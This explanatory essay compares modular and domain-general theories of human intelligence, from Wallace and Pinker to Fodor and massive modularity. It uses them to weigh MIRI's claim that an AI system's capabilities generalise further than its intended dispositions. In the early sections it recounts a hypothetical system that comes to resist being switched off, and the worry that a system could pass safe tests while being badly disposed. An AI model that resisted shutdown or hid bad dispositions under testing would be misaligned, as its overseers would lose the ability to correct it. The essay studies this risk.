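# Modular and domain-general accounts of human intelligence, and what they show about how far capabilities transfer

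## What is the question, and why does it bear on trained AI systems?

For nearly all of our species' history, humans lived in small groups and fed themselves by gathering and hunting, and the human brain evolved under those conditions. Natural selection never favored skill at orbital mechanics, yet engineers learned enough of it to land two people on the Moon in July 1969. Other people have learned algebra, surgery and programming in much the same way.

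Cognitive scientists disagree about why human abilities reach so far. Some credit a general-purpose intelligence that works on almost any subject. Others hold that the mind is largely a set of specialised mechanisms, each evolved for one sort of problem, and that people calculate and design rockets by putting old mechanisms to new uses. Still others credit the knowledge that human groups build up over generations. The dispute now also interests some writers on artificial intelligence, who treat the human record as the best evidence about how far a trained system's abilities will spread, and whether its motives will spread with them.

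### The terms

A domain is a class of problems or inputs that share subject matter, such as faces or numbers. A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one domain. A mechanism that only recognised faces would be a module, though researchers use the term in stricter and looser senses. A domain-general mechanism works on problems from many domains. The ability to hold a few items in mind for some seconds is a plausible example, since people use it both to follow a recipe and to add up prices. A novel domain is one that played no part in the selection or training that shaped a mind or system. Novelty comes in degrees. Driving is a novel domain for humans, but it involves judging distances and avoiding collisions, which our primate ancestors also did when they ran.

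Transfer is better performance in one task or domain because of learning or selection in another. Near transfer is between similar tasks, as when someone who can drive a car quickly learns to drive a van. Far transfer is between dissimilar tasks, as it would be if chess lessons raised a child's marks in arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrate why some learning transfers better than other learning in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, can find a way round rush-hour traffic, and would have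 a head start if asked to lay out another town's streets.

A capability is what a person or system can do when it tries, and a disposition is what it tends to pursue, prefer or avoid. An accountant may know how to hide income from the tax office and never do it. Writers on AI also call dispositions propensities or values, and call a system aligned when its dispositions are the ones its makers intended. Knowing about a disposition is a capability, and does not require having the disposition. In another part of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can imitate friendliness without being friendly.

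### How a language model gets its capabilities and dispositions

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple connected units, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the training algorithm adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes. In pretraining, the model predicts each successive fragment of a very large body of text. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the model's billions of weights would have improved the predictions, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In post-training, developers then adjust the model's behaviour with examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs that a human rater or an automatic check approves.

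Post-training adds to the capabilities a model gains in pretraining, as well as shaping its dispositions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. Developers also train for dispositions. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company hopes they will have. Training for capabilities and training for dispositions change the same weights.

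An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. A model trained only on romantic English poetry could continue a new poem in that style, but a railway timetable would be out of distribution for it. The term covers situations as well as subjects. Suppose a model has handled invoices only under supervision, in exercises where errors have no consequences. It is out of distribution when it starts paying real invoices without supervision, even if every invoice resembles those in the exercises.

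### The inference from human evolution

The argument that ties the human record to AI appeared in two essays of 2022. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, by Yudkowsky, is a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn about as wide a range of things as people can. Soares followed with a post on what he called the "sharp left turn", the point at which a system starts to work really well in domains far beyond its training. Neither author numbers the steps of the argument, but in order they are roughly as follows.

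1. Natural selection acted on ancestral tasks, such as finding food, choosing mates and keeping allies.
2. Human competence nevertheless reached novel domains, among them mathematics, physics and engineering.
3. It reached them through a general mechanism.
4. Human motives did not come to aim at reproductive fitness, although selection favoured whatever increased it.
5. Training a neural network resembles natural selection in the relevant respects.

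*Conclusion:* the capabilities of a trained system will generalise further than its dispositions.

The Moon landing also shows the gap between ancestral tasks and modern competence. Soares remarks that nobody had to spend generations "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers" before a rocket could fly. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster and deeper in metal craft of their own design, and they managed it "not through special instincts, but by the sheer versatility of our minds".

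That phrase already contains premise 3, the claim that a general mechanism made this possible, which doesn't follow just from the fact that people build submarines and needs its own argument. The usual argument starts from how many abilities arrived together. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay of April 2023, observes that selection never tuned the brain for any science, yet humans evolved abilities that "unlock all of these sciences at once". A shared mechanism that selection had built for other reasons would explain this, whereas a separate lucky accident for each science would be a strange coincidence. GreaterWrong's encyclopaedia entry *General intelligence* makes the same case by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. Humans are better at smithing, ship-handling and fighting with a spear, which look like unrelated skills. The entry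 argues that if these tasks had no mental work in common, there would be no reason for one species to be better at all of them.

The general mechanism in this argument differs from the general factor, or *g*, of intelligence testing, a statistical factor that reflects the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests. *g* arises from differences between people, whereas the argument from evolution concerns what nearly all people have and chimpanzees lack. GreaterWrong compares the two questions to asking why some pigeons fly faster than others and asking how birds stay up at all. Someone trying to build the first aircraft needs an answer to the second question.

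Premise 4, about motives, rests on the familiar observation that humans do not make fitness their goal. Fitness here means success in passing on genes, whether through one's own children or through relatives. As Soares tells it, our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genes. Their descendants can, but instead of eating and mating for the sake of fitness, he writes, "they invent condoms". Yudkowsky concludes more generally that optimising hard for one exact quantity need not produce a mind that pursues that quantity, and he adds that this "is what happened in the only case we know about".

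Premise 5, the comparison between natural selection and training, extends the argument from people to machines. Yudkowsky and Soares describe natural selection and gradient descent as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Both test what an organism or model does, with no direct view of why it does it. They grant that the two also differ a good deal, most of all in how much information each can write into a mind. Others accept the general form of the comparison but replace natural selection with another process. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens training a model for a particular task to the work of an animal breeder, who has a goal and picks the parents to reach it.

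Yudkowsky concludes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." This applies only to systems whose skills extend far beyond their training. He expects the asymmetry because he thinks a "relatively simple core structure" underlies competence in every domain, so a system that has learned enough tasks will have learned much of what the others require. He notes that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but cannot drive blue ones. He sees no comparable core that would pull a system's goals towards those its makers intended, partly because contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals.

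Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in video games and simulations. It trains them to let certain characters switch them off, to refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training goes well. Then one system becomes far more competent in domains far from the games. The thinking skills it learned in training still work there, but it no longer accepts being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running. Soares does not find the correct moral answers reassuring, which makes sense in the terms used here, since answering a moral question is a capability.

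Yudkowsky argues that developers have to train AI systems under safe conditions and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, because they cannot let a dangerous system do serious harm and then penalise it. Capabilities have to carry over too, since developers cannot train a system through a million failed attempts at a large real-world project. If he is right, a system could pass every safe test and still be both capable and badly disposed in the first situation where it could do serious harm.

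### Where the modularity debate enters

Of the five premises, premise 3, about a general mechanism, is most directly a claim in cognitive science, and researchers are divided on it. The paper *Evolution of Domain-Generality* takes a position close to the one the inference needs. It describes domain-general mechanisms as fallible but powerful tools for reaching evolutionary goals in novel environments, and gives working memory and analogical reasoning a large role in them. This account strengthens premise 3. It does not affect the premise about motives, but it sharpens the contrast between the two, because a general reasoner could then pursue old, specialised wants in places where those wants no longer lead to more offspring.

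Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, dispute the common story that humans became intelligent by giving up instincts in favour of general-purpose learning. In *The Enigma of Intelligence* they conclude that people have an "improvisational intelligence" and also a large and varied set of evolved programs, each dedicated to a particular class of problem, such as acquiring grammar. If people rely mostly on specialised programs even in new fields, premise 3 is doubtful. The premise that people reached novel domains is also somewhat weaker, since a field that draws on old machinery for judging space or quantity is less novel than it looks. The premise about motives gains support, because we would expect a mind made of specialised parts to contain specialised wants. But reasoning and motives would then both be collections of old adaptations, and it would no longer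 be obvious why one should transfer further than the other.

Each camp accepts part of the other's view. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* describes general mechanisms that work on information from modules, and Cosmides and Tooby accept that people improvise. Even GreaterWrong, which argues for a central general ability, says that programmers have to adapt a visual cortex that evolved for evading tigers, and that this is one reason they program so badly. So the disagreement is mostly about whether people rely more on modules or on general mechanisms when they enter a new field.

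People who build AI are having a version of the same argument, and the two sides partly talk past each other. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Prize winner then leaving Meta, called the generality of human intelligence an illusion and offered as proof how badly people play chess ("We suck"). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that it was remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains "evolved for hunter gathering". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, then made the sceptical case at length, arguing that people can handle only a tiny fraction of the problems that a computer could in principle solve.

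Yudkowsky and Soares concede that much, including for chess, but premise 3 requires only that one mechanism enabled people to enter many fields that had played no part in natural selection, not that people can do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that people adapt superbly but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", which does bear on the premise. How much this weakens it depends on how one defines the range. Chess falls outside the range if it is classed as a board game, but arguably inside if it is classed as spatial reasoning combined with outwitting a rival.

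The cultural explanation complicates premises 3 and 5. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had studied calculus, ballistics and metallurgy, which other people had worked out over centuries, so in one sense rocketry was within their training. If that is the main explanation, the general mechanism in premise 3 is largely social, and a single human brain without schooling could do much less than the Moon landing suggests. The comparison in premise 5 also changes, because a language model pretrains on the written record of human culture, which may be more like a pupil's education than like natural selection.

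## Why was human skill at mathematics a puzzle for natural selection?

The puzzle is almost as old as the theory of natural selection, which Alfred Russel Wallace developed independently of Charles Darwin. Two colleagues presented papers by both men to the Linnean Society of London in 1858. By 1869, Wallace had decided that selection could not have produced the human mind. He hinted at this near the end of a magazine article that April and argued it at length in 1870.

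### Wallace's argument

Wallace, in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, began with a principle Darwin also held, that selection preserves a change only if it helps the animal that has it. Selection can therefore improve an animal only as much as it needs to survive against its rivals, and it cannot prepare an organ for later needs. If an organ was far better than its owner's way of life required, he argued, something other than selection must have produced it.

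Wallace thought the human brain was such an organ. Using the skull collections of his day, he put the average brain capacity at 94 cubic inches for what he called the Teutonic family, 91 for the Inuit and 77 for the San of southern Africa. An orang-utan had a capacity of 28 and a gorilla 30. The few prehistoric skulls then known were not much smaller than those of living people.

Wallace then compared what people did with these brains, and his clearest case was mathematics. The best mathematics students at Cambridge often earned more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list. Some peoples, he wrote, counted only to three or five, and could not add two and three without the objects in front of them. He put the difference in ability between such a person and a good mathematician at more than a thousand to one, although their brains might differ in size by only six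 to five. Wallace thought foraging took no more thought than the hunting done by wolves or jaguars. So the forager's brain could, with training, do far more than foraging required.

On these premises, selection should have given foragers "a brain a little superior to that of an ape", but they had one "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution for a purpose, much as breeders had produced the London dray-horse.

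His ranking of peoples was a Victorian prejudice, and skull volume is a crude measure of what a brain can do, but the puzzle does not depend on either. Children whose grandparents lived by foraging can learn algebra at school, and it is hard to see how their more distant ancestors would have used the ability.

Before Wallace's 1869 article reached him, Darwin wrote that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child", meaning natural selection. The article dismayed him. On 14 April 1869 he wrote to Wallace, "I differ grievously from you", and said he saw no need for an additional cause in the human case. Wallace replied on 18 April that certain "remarkable phenomena", meaning those of spiritualism, had changed his mind. His interest in spiritualism may explain why he welcomed the conclusion, but it doesn't refute his argument.

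### Old traits in new uses

One weak point in the argument is the assumption that if selection did not favour an ability, it did not produce the organ that has it. An organ that evolved for one use may turn out to have others. The American philosopher Chauncey Wright asked in *Limits of Natural Selection*, his 1870 review of Wallace's book, why a forager's surplus abilities might not be "only incidental to the powers which are directly serviceable". He compared them to suction. Many animals feed by suction, which is also how a pump works, but nobody would say that these animals have a faculty they do not need.

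Wright also suggested that the serviceable power was language. He thought that even a slight ability to invent and use arbitrary signs might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else, and every human society has that ability. On this view, a philosopher has the same basic faculties as a forager, but uses them more persistently and benefits from what civilisation has handed down.

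Biologists called a trait that later gains a new use a "preadaptation", but the word embarrassed them because it suggested foresight. Gould and Vrba (1982) offered a replacement in *Exaptation*. They defined an adaptation as a feature that selection built for its current use. An exaptation also helps its owner survive or reproduce, but it evolved for another use, or for none, and took on its current one later.

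Feathers are their best-known example. On a common account, feathers first evolved as insulation. Larger ones on the forelimbs then helped the animal catch insects, and were used for flight only later. Selection went on refining them once birds were in the air, so a modern wing is a mixture of exaptation and adaptation. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings as a sunshade, spreading them over shallow water so that it can see the fish. Gould and Vrba did not insist that this history of feathers was right, but they said that a small running dinosaur with feathers would support it. Palaeontologists have dug up several in China since the 1990s.

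Gould and Vrba discussed Wallace's case. They wrote that selection certainly built the brain for some set of functions, but that its intricate structure also lets it work in countless ways unrelated to those functions. We therefore cannot use what people now do with their brains to infer why the brain evolved.

This removes the contradiction Wallace saw, but it explains little about how foragers' abilities made mathematics possible. It is easy to see from a feather's shape why something that keeps an animal warm might also help it fly, but there is no such obvious connection between stalking game and proving theorems. To find one, we need to know what the brain did for foragers and which of those abilities mathematicians use. The label "exaptation" also may not fit, because an exaptation has to raise fitness now, and it is doubtful that algebra gives people more surviving children.

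### The cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) tries to supply the missing connection by arguing that foraging demands a great deal of reasoning and that people extend this reasoning to abstract subjects by analogy.

The first step comes from Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*. As Pinker retells it, almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of some other organism that would be better off keeping it. Over many generations, prey evolve speed or armour and plants evolve poisons, while their eaters evolve greater speed or a liver that breaks the poisons down. Humans escaped this pattern because they can work out within a lifetime how to build a trap, leach the poison from a root or drive a herd into an ambush. Their prey can respond only by evolving, which is far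 too slow. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Forever Fresh…from the archives*, which summarises the 1987 paper, calls these methods "surprise attacks". The cognitive niche is the opportunity that any environment offers to an animal that can reason about causes and cooperate.

Pinker's main illustration is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon watched among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Armadillos live several feet underground, in burrows that run for many yards and have several entrances. The hunters know a burrow is in use when a particular cloud of insects hovers at its mouth. They light a pile of crust from an old termite nest at the entrance, since it burns slowly and gives off heavy smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere shows them the other entrances, which they seal with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for the animal,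 and dig where they hear it.

In the hunt Chagnon describes, they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tore down a vine, tied a knot in the end, and fed it into the burrow, twirling it as he pushed. The knot made a noise against the walls. His companions followed the noise from above and marked the place where it stopped. He broke the vine off at the entrance, pulled it out, and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow. The others dug at the mark and found the armadillo on the first attempt, dead from the smoke.

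Wallace had denied that foragers hunt with more ingenuity than a jaguar. When his usual method did not work, the man with the vine made the vine into a measuring instrument. He needed to know how smoke suffocates, how sound travels through soil, and how a length below ground corresponds to one above it. If ancestral foragers often had to think in this way, their brains did not exceed their needs, which contradicts the second premise of Wallace's argument.

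Pinker also cites figures that the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan gathered on hunter-gatherers. Men consume more calories than they produce until the age of 18. Their production peaks at 32, stays level until 45 and then declines gently until 65. Pinker infers that hunting depends on knowledge, which takes a long childhood to acquire and pays off over a long life. The late peak supports him, because sprinters are usually past their best by 32, and hunters should be too if hunting relied mainly on speed. But the figures don't show whether men hunt well because they have learned to reason about animals or because they have copied many good techniques. Chagnon's hunters did both, since Pinker accepts that they learned some of their methods from earlier generations. Advocates of the rival "cultural niche" account hold that people rely mostly on such inherited methods.

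It is also unclear why only our ancestors took this path. Large brains need a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so the benefits must have been unusually high. Pinker suggests that free hands, a taste for meat and life in groups made the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. He grants that this is hard to test statistically because there is only one species like ours.

### Improvising with local facts

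In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) distinguish two kinds of intelligence, both of which appear in the armadillo hunt. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, and improvisational intelligence is the ability to devise solutions to new ones. The trick with the vine was improvised, while the armadillo's burrowing is dedicated. Burrowing works well against most predators, but the armadillo cannot revise it when smoke comes down the tunnel.

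Improvisation depends on facts that instinct cannot use. Selection can build into a species only what holds over many generations, whereas "this tunnel bends towards the stream" may be true of one burrow for one season. Such facts are valuable to a hunter, but if he took them for general truths, he would dig in the wrong place at other burrows. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind stores each fact with a kind of tag that records where, when or according to whom it holds, and that keeps it out of inferences about anything else. If the hunter finds the same bend in burrow after burrow, he can drop the tag. They call this system scope syntax.

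The same arrangement would explain how people can think about a plan, a story or somebody else's mistaken belief without believing it themselves. A child can pretend that a banana is a telephone, for example, without coming to think that it is one. The proposal rests largely on the argument that any mind that improvises would need a system of this kind. That is a reason to look for such a system in the brain, but it is weaker evidence than finding one would be.

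Critics of the idea that selection favoured improvisation ask how it could have done so, since selection responds to what recurs and a new problem has by definition not come up before. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman agrees that rare events exert little steady pressure. But he argues that the focus should be on complexity and unpredictability rather than novelty, because situations too complex and unpredictable for a ready-made response came up constantly, especially as human groups grew larger. Feuds among thirty relatives, for example, are an old problem even though no two are alike, and someone who could work out who would side with whom had an advantage in all of them.

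Kaufman adds that one could describe complex, unpredictable situations as a single very broad domain, and general reasoning as the mechanism specialised for it. He prefers not to, but some of the disagreement between modular and general accounts may be about how broad a domain can be. Cosmides and Tooby hold that improvisation itself draws on specialised systems, as the hunters drew on what they already understood about animals and space.

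### From moving objects to abstract thought

None of this yet explains mathematics. Pinker's second step, which he calls metaphorical abstraction, starts from ordinary grammar. In "The messenger went from Paris to Istanbul", the verb and the prepositions describe a journey. English speakers use the same pattern when nothing has to move, as when "the inheritance went to Fred", a traffic light "went from green to red", or a meeting goes from 3:00 to 4:00. They also extend the language of force from physical objects to people. Rose can force a door to open, force Sadie to leave, or force herself to do something.

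These patterns are useful because certain inferences carry over with them. If a ball rolls from the table to the floor, it is now on the floor and was not there before. If Michael gives Lisa a book, she now owns it and did not before. Knowing that a force acted lets a person infer what would have happened without it. The door would have stayed shut if Rose had not pushed it, and Sadie would have stayed if Rose had not made her go. Pinker points out that a thing's position behaves like the value of a variable, and force like causation in general. A person who has those two notions, and can combine them into longer chains as grammar combines phrases, has the basic elements of scientific thinking.

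Pinker offers three kinds of evidence that speakers think with these metaphors rather than just learning them by rote. Young children produce versions they cannot have heard from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" Experiments have found that simple spatial reasoning interferes with thinking about time and possession. And one event can remind adults of another that shares only its abstract structure. For example, a barber who will not cut a man's hair short enough reminds him of his wife, who will not cook his steak well enough done. The children's mistakes are the most persuasive evidence, because the interference could arise simply from both tasks competing for attention, and the barber anecdote cannot show how often such remindings lead to anything useful.

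Pinker mostly rejects exaptation as an explanation of where mental mechanisms came from. He thinks ordinary selection for reasoning, cooperation and language is enough. But his second step is effectively an exaptation, because in it people apply faculties for space and force to subjects those faculties did not evolve for.

Pinker also concedes that people reason poorly in many ways without teaching. In most times and places, they have had number words only for "one", "two" and "many", and have estimated anything larger. Their intuitive physics resembles the medieval theory of impetus, in which a thrown stone carries a push inside it that gradually runs out. They think each species has a hidden essence and living things have a vital force. To learn science, people have to drop these intuitions and apply other concepts to the subject. A chemistry student, for example, learns to think of a substance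 as a collection of tiny connected objects, and children extend their sense of number partly by linking it to positions along a line. *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* groups mathematical expertise with chess and farming techniques, which people acquire from their culture, and groups language with fear and humour, which are part of normal human development.

Pinker thinks this makes Wallace's puzzle partly a false one, since selection does not have to explain a talent that most people never show unless someone teaches them. But Wallace also thought the faculty lay dormant in foragers, and he wanted to know why they had it at all. The need for teaching does make the problem smaller, because it is easier to explain how people can learn mathematics than how they could develop it unaided. Pinker's answer to the rest of the problem depends on whether analogy can explain that learning.

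### Does the account predict mathematics?

The cognitive niche account explains human skill at mathematics mostly after the fact. If no amount of schooling had ever taught anyone algebra, a defender of the account could have replied that foragers had no use for algebra, and that analogies with space and force do not extend that far. Since the account could have fitted either outcome, the fact that people can learn algebra is weak evidence for it.

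The account does better on the details of learning. It implies that students should struggle most where their untaught intuitions are wrong, as they are about impetus, and that people should borrow mainly from concrete subjects to think about abstract ones. The children's errors that Pinker quotes fit the second prediction, but he chose them to illustrate it.

In Pinker's account, the intuitive theories of objects, living things and other people are specialised. But the process that applies them to new subjects is domain-general in the sense used here, because it links any two subjects with the same logical structure. If Pinker is right, people became able to do mathematics by using this general process to reuse specialised theories.

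In 2010 Pinker also proposed a test using genetics. If intelligence, language and social life evolved together under selection, many of the genes that specifically affect them should show statistical signs of selection in the human lineage. A theory that attributes the change to a single mutation, or simply to a larger brain, would not predict this. He cited two genes as early support. Damage to FOXP2 impairs speech and grammar, the human version differs from that of the great apes in two places, and its pattern of variation had suggested selection. Damage to ASPM causes an abnormally small brain and lowered intelligence, and that gene also showed signs of selection since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

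The FOXP2 evidence has since weakened. Neanderthals carried the same two changes, so these cannot explain what sets modern humans apart from them. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues re-examined the gene in a larger and more varied set of human genomes and found no sign of recent selection, though selection much further back remains possible. ASPM was weak support even in 2010, because its best-known effect is on overall brain size, and Pinker had wanted genes whose effects went beyond that. Better genetic evidence would bear only on his first step, the claim that selection favoured reasoning, language and cooperation, and not on whether people reach mathematics by analogy with space and force.

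## Is the mind a collection of specialised mechanisms?

Pinker's account of how people came to do mathematics requires both specialised theories of objects and other people and a general process that applies those theories to new subjects. Cognitive scientists have argued for four decades about whether the mind contains any such general process. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor framed the debate in 1983 with a short book, *The Modularity of Mind*, in which he argued that modules handle perception but not thinking.

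### Fodor's modules

Fodor listed nine features that he expected modules to have. Hearing speech in one's own language, which he counted as a kind of perception, illustrates all nine.

- *Domain specificity:* the mechanism works on speech and not on other sounds.
- *Mandatory operation:* a listener cannot choose to hear a familiar language as mere noise.
- *Limited access:* the listener is aware of the words, but not of the steps that turned sound into words.
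- *Speed:* the process takes a fraction of a second.
- *Encapsulation:* it draws on only a small part of what the listener knows.
- *Shallow outputs:* it delivers the words, but no verdict on whether the speaker is lying.
- *Fixed neural architecture:* particular brain circuits do the work.
- *Characteristic breakdown:* a stroke can destroy the ability and spare much else.
- *Characteristic development:* children acquire it in much the same order and at similar ages.

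Fodor allowed that a system could be more or less modular, and he did not treat the list as a definition. He thought the essence of modularity was encapsulation, which the Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Knowing the lengths does not change how the lines look. Fodor thought perception ought to work this way, since an animal that saw whatever it expected or wanted to see would soon die.

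Fodor held that deciding what to believe is different. A juror deciding whether a witness is telling the truth may find that a bus timetable, the weather or a remark the witness made last year matters. Nobody could list the relevant facts in advance, and the juror also has to consider how well the story fits with everything else she believes. Fodor concluded that encapsulated mechanisms could not do this kind of thinking, and he called whatever does it "central systems". On his view, people rely mainly on central systems when they work out how to do something new.

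### Massive modularity

Evolutionary psychologists extended the idea of modules to thinking itself. Cosmides and Tooby compared the mind to a confederation of "hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", with separate ones for recognising faces, keeping track of one's position and detecting cheats. The anthropologist Dan Sperber went further. By his account in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, he proposed that the mind was modular "through and through", with some modules no bigger than a single concept, and even Tooby gently warned him against going too far.

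Few of these writers use "module" in Fodor's sense. The philosopher Peter Carruthers starts from the everyday sense in which a hi-fi system is modular, because its parts have separate jobs and one can break while the others keep working. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, he expects modules to use little of the information stored elsewhere in the mind, and he expects many, but not all, of them to be domain-specific.

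In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban defined a module even more loosely, as any mechanism with a specialised function, which therefore accepts only certain kinds of input. Those kinds can be defined by form instead of subject matter. For example, they count a rule that takes "if p then q" and p, and returns q, as domain-specific because it accepts only inputs of that form, even though the statements can be about any subject.

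Fodor had complained that on such a definition every box in a psychologist's flow diagram would be a module. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, agrees that all mental mechanisms would probably qualify. Massive modularity would then be true but tell us almost nothing about transfer, because a module in this sense could serve every domain. The claim that matters for transfer is that even our reasoning mechanisms are each specialised for a subject matter. Its defenders have three main arguments.

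### Do specialists outperform generalists?

Cosmides and Tooby sum up the argument with the proverb "a jack of all trades is master of none". In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) sets it out roughly as follows.

1. When two problems need different solutions, a single solution to both will work less well than two specialised ones.
2. Natural selection favours whatever works better, so it will tend to replace general mechanisms with specialised ones.
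3. Our ancestors had to solve a great many different problems, such as finding food, choosing mates, avoiding poisons and raising children.

*Conclusion:* the human mind contains many specialised mechanisms.

To support the view that the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms, Carruthers compares it to the body, where nobody expects one organ to do the work of both the heart and the liver. But the body also has parts with many uses, such as hands, which can throw, dig and tie knots.

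Step 1 is the weak point because it compares solutions one problem at a time, whereas animals face their problems together. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, use the example of a crab with some predators that attack with pincers and others that crush. A defence designed only against pincers might work better than a hard shell against that attack, but it is no help if a crusher attacks five minutes later. When problems are related and arise together, a fairly general solution can be the best one overall. Villena adds that selection can only choose among existing variants, and that there are other possibilities besides a mind made wholly of specialists and a mind with one all-purpose device.

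Step 3 also has a difficulty that philosophers call the grain problem. Choosing a mate might be one problem or several, such as judging health, judging age and recognising kin. Without a principled way to count the problems, we cannot infer how many mechanisms there should be or how narrow each one is.

### Can a general learner discover what counts as success?

Cosmides and Tooby also argued that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive at all.

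1. To learn from mistakes, a learner needs some standard of what a mistake is.
2. The standard differs between domains. In choosing a sexual partner, it is a mistake to pick a sibling, while in trade it is a mistake to let oneself be cheated.
3. A learner cannot discover all these standards by observation, because some depend on effects that show only over many generations.

*Conclusion:* evolution must have supplied specialised mechanisms.

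Their example for step 3 is the biologist William Hamilton's rule for when selection favours helping a relative. It favours helping when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is what the helper loses, *B* is what the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so helping a sister passes on more of the helper's genes only if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. For a first cousin *r* is one eighth, so the gain has to be more than eight times the loss. People can't see these quantities, and they get no feedback afterwards that would show they had helped a cousin slightly too much.

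Samuels replies that the argument shows, at most, that the mind is not a blank slate. The argument conflates two meanings of "domain-general mechanism", one that is not dedicated to a single domain and one that also has no inborn knowledge of any domain. Only the second would have to discover every standard for itself. In Samuels's alternative, the Library Model, people are born with bodies of knowledge about particular domains, such as physical objects and other minds, but think about all of them with the same general machinery, much as one reader can use many specialised books. If people were born knowing that siblings matter more than cousins, for example, they would not have to find this out.

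The Library Model also weakens the argument that specialised mechanisms outperform general ones, because even if specialised solutions are better, the knowledge could be specialised rather than the processor. Samuels doubts that anyone knows how to show that a dedicated processor would beat a general one with the same information. Wheeler and Atkinson concede that a general processor with the right information could have solved our ancestors' problems, but they expect it would have been slower. As evidence, they compare Shakey, an early robot, with later robots that had a separate control layer for each behaviour. Shakey planned with a general problem-solving program and took a long time to move blocks around a room, while the later robots coped with busy offices. The robots differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about brains.

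It is hard to tell by experiment whether the mind has specialised mechanisms or a general processor that draws on specialised bodies of knowledge. To test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs, psychologists show them a doll, Sally, who puts a marble in one place and leaves. Another doll, Anne, then moves it. A child who understands says that Sally will look where she left it, and most four-year-olds get this right. In the studies Samuels cites, many autistic adolescents and adults with normal IQs found such tasks hard, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually passed them despite IQs in the 50s and 60s. Both accounts can explain this difference. Autism may damage a module for understanding minds that Williams syndrome spares, or it may damage the knowledge about minds that a general processor uses. People with Williams syndrome also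 fail harder questions about other minds, which could mean that their module is partly damaged, or that a weak general processor is using intact knowledge.

### Does unconstrained search explode?

Someone choosing among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. Carruthers thinks this growth is the most important reason to believe in massive modularity.

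1. The mind works by computation.
2. A computation that has to consult everything a person knows could not finish in any useful time.
3. Only encapsulated mechanisms avoid having to do so.

*Conclusion:* the mind consists wholly or largely of modules.

The problem is in step 3, because encapsulation is only one way to keep a search short. Knowledge of the problem can also shorten it, as can using rules of thumb and stopping early. Carruthers himself describes a simple mechanism for deciding what to do. It takes the strongest current desire and looks for a belief about what would satisfy it. If the person can do that here and now, they do it. Otherwise the mechanism looks for a belief about how to bring it about, and after a certain number of steps it moves on to the next desire. Carruthers counts this as a module because it uses so little information. But it can work on a desire for food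 or for tenure, so it is domain-general in the sense used here. The argument supports mechanisms that use little information, and these need not be specialised by subject.

Fodor answered the massive modularists in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He accepted that nobody knew how a computation could draw on everything a person believes. But he argued that people's thinking plainly is sensitive to context in this way, so massive modularity is false and the computational theory of mind cannot yet explain thought. He also objected that specialised mechanisms need a less specialised one to direct inputs to them. If one module handles triangles and another handles squares, something that accepts both shapes must decide which goes where.

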